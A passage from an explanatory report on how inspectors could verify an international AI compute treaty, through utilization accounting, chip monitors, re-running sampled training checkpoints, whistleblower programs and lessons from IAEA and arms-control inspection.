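Utilization is the assumption most likely to cause this. If inspectors thought the chips could reach 40% when they really reached 35%, an honest company's accounts would show a 12.5% gap every month, which is more than the share of a year's computation that the forbidden run would take. Over a year, the gap would add up to about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or more than one and a half forbidden runs.

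### How long the tools would take

Chips could produce a better record than any outside meter by signing a log of their own work. Baker and colleagues consider this the most transparent option, but also the one with the most severe security problems. They cite Intel's count of 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in its own and a competitor's security features. If the chips in use proved insecure, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart favor attaching a separate, secure monitor to existing chips. They think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, but most other methods need years of research.

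Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that nobody could yet verify rules on data center computing, but that inspectors could do so after five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe would need special monitoring hardware in data centers and a separate data center that both sides had checked and trusted. They based the estimate on the pessimistic assumptions that training across many sites would be efficient, that training methods would improve rapidly, that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty would cover even that work. A narrower treaty might be verifiable sooner.

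Their five-year estimate depends on someone making the effort. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one family of monitoring devices, and another $2 million to $10 million in expected funding, announced in 2025, for a wider range of chip-based methods. They say inspectors might need a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One for every server rack might be enough if inspectors accepted larger errors.

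### Samples: running part of the work again

A balance is accurate only if the declared uses in it are true. Inspectors could ask whether an AI company's declared uses are plausible, as they did with Iraq's claim about hospitals. Baker and colleagues give the example of a company that claims to have used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations.

Inspectors could also repeat part of the declared work. During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model. Inspectors would pick two consecutive checkpoints at random and continue training from the earlier one with the declared data and code. If the declaration is true, the result should closely match the later checkpoint. For inference, they would rerun a random sample of customers' questions through the model and compare the answers with the originals.

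In the example above, suppose 9% of the year's declared work never took place. If inspectors re-ran 25 randomly chosen pieces and always recognized a false one, they would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one false piece. Their real chances would be lower. Baker and colleagues report that these methods have had only limited testing, and they can't rule out new ways of producing a false match.

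Two honest runs of the same computation may not match exactly, for example because chips may add numbers in a different order and so round them differently. Baker and colleagues list six such obstacles for inference and think each has a fairly simple remedy. In some training experiments, the variation between honest runs was small compared with the signs of a false declaration.

An AI company would be very reluctant to send its model and data to an outside laboratory. Baker and colleagues propose a small "trusted cluster" instead. The inspectors would supply and guard the machines, and the company would control what left the room, so that little more than a verdict came out. Scher and Thiergart call computing equipment that both sides trust "a tall order."

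Re-running declared work, like the trial of Al Hakam's feed on chickens, can only confirm what the owner declared. It can't find traces of undeclared work the way the swabs at Kalaye Electric could, so inspectors still need compute accounting to show that the chips did no other sizable work.

### Insiders

The two Soviet defectors were valuable because they knew the purpose of the work, which few others were officially told. Compute accounting would let inspectors learn useful things from people who knew far less. An engineer who didn't know what a model was for could still report that a cluster was busy in March, when its owner had declared it idle.

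A large AI project also involves a lot of people. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers had publicly listed for three models:

| Model | Developer | Listed contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 287 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 529 |
| Gemini | Google DeepMind | 1,254 |

These lists probably leave out people such as construction and maintenance workers, who might know about an undeclared site.

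Baker and colleagues suggest that developers regularly send relevant staff to an office that the inspectors control. If everyone stayed for the same length of time, a whistleblower would not stand out. Inspectors could ask employees whether the declarations about their work were accurate. The employees would read the declarations on a screen that neither side's representative could see, so they should be harder to intimidate than Iraq's scientists were.

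Rewards might encourage people to come forward. Wasil and colleagues describe three whistleblowers who received $83 million after revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money, for which it paid a $415 million settlement. But those employees were reporting a bank to their own government. An engineer who reported a secret state project might have to leave the country, so Baker and colleagues also mention asylum. Because rewards can attract false accusations, Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when other evidence confirms the report.

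Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues consider them the simplest methods to introduce at short notice, but say their reliability is unclear because a state might confine a violation to a small group of loyal people. They also expect AI to take over some engineering work, which would leave fewer people who could report a violation. The Soviet case supports their caution, since Biopreparat employed thousands of people for 16 years before Pasechnik defected.

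### Lessons from nuclear and chemical inspection

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) matches 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible AI counterparts and rates how feasible each would be. It rates a public database of news, research papers and shipping information as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without permission. It rates voluntary reporting by AI companies as medium, and a compulsory list of all the hardware in a data center as low, because no organization has the power to demand one.

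These ratings measure how easily someone could introduce a tool, and the easiest tools may provide the weakest evidence. A database of public information would mostly contain what companies chose to announce. The hardware list would be more useful, but on its own it would show only what a site could do, as the fermenters did at Al Hakam. Inspectors could use it as one side of a balance only if they also knew how many hours the machines ran. The IAEA also combines sources, and Krawec attributes its success to comparing what states report with what its inspectors collect and with information from elsewhere.

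Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 inspection and monitoring arrangements in 33 arms control treaties and found that inspectors employed by an international organization use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom states send to check each other. They conclude that an AI treaty should rely first on continuous monitoring of, for example, power grids and chip exports, with site visits as a backstop. Their data cover the methods negotiators chose, not how well those methods caught violators. The case for continuous monitoring is still stronger than those figures alone suggest, because nobody can count chip-hours afterward.

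They also recommend that unusual readings trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. In their account, states don't demand inspections of a violator that has a powerful ally. Automatic triggers would avoid this problem, but honest mistakes would also set them off. In the illustration, a trigger set at 10% would send inspectors to a company just for running its chips at 35% instead of 40%. With hundreds of lawful clusters and perhaps one violator, most visits would be to innocent sites.

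Baker and colleagues would therefore have inspectors respond to an unclear result by first asking for an explanation, then investigating the discrepancy, then demanding closer monitoring of that site, and only later asking for a temporary halt or a penalty. UNSCOM did something similar over Iraq's growth medium, but it was investigating production that had ended about four years earlier. Inspectors who wanted to stop a training run might have only 33 days.
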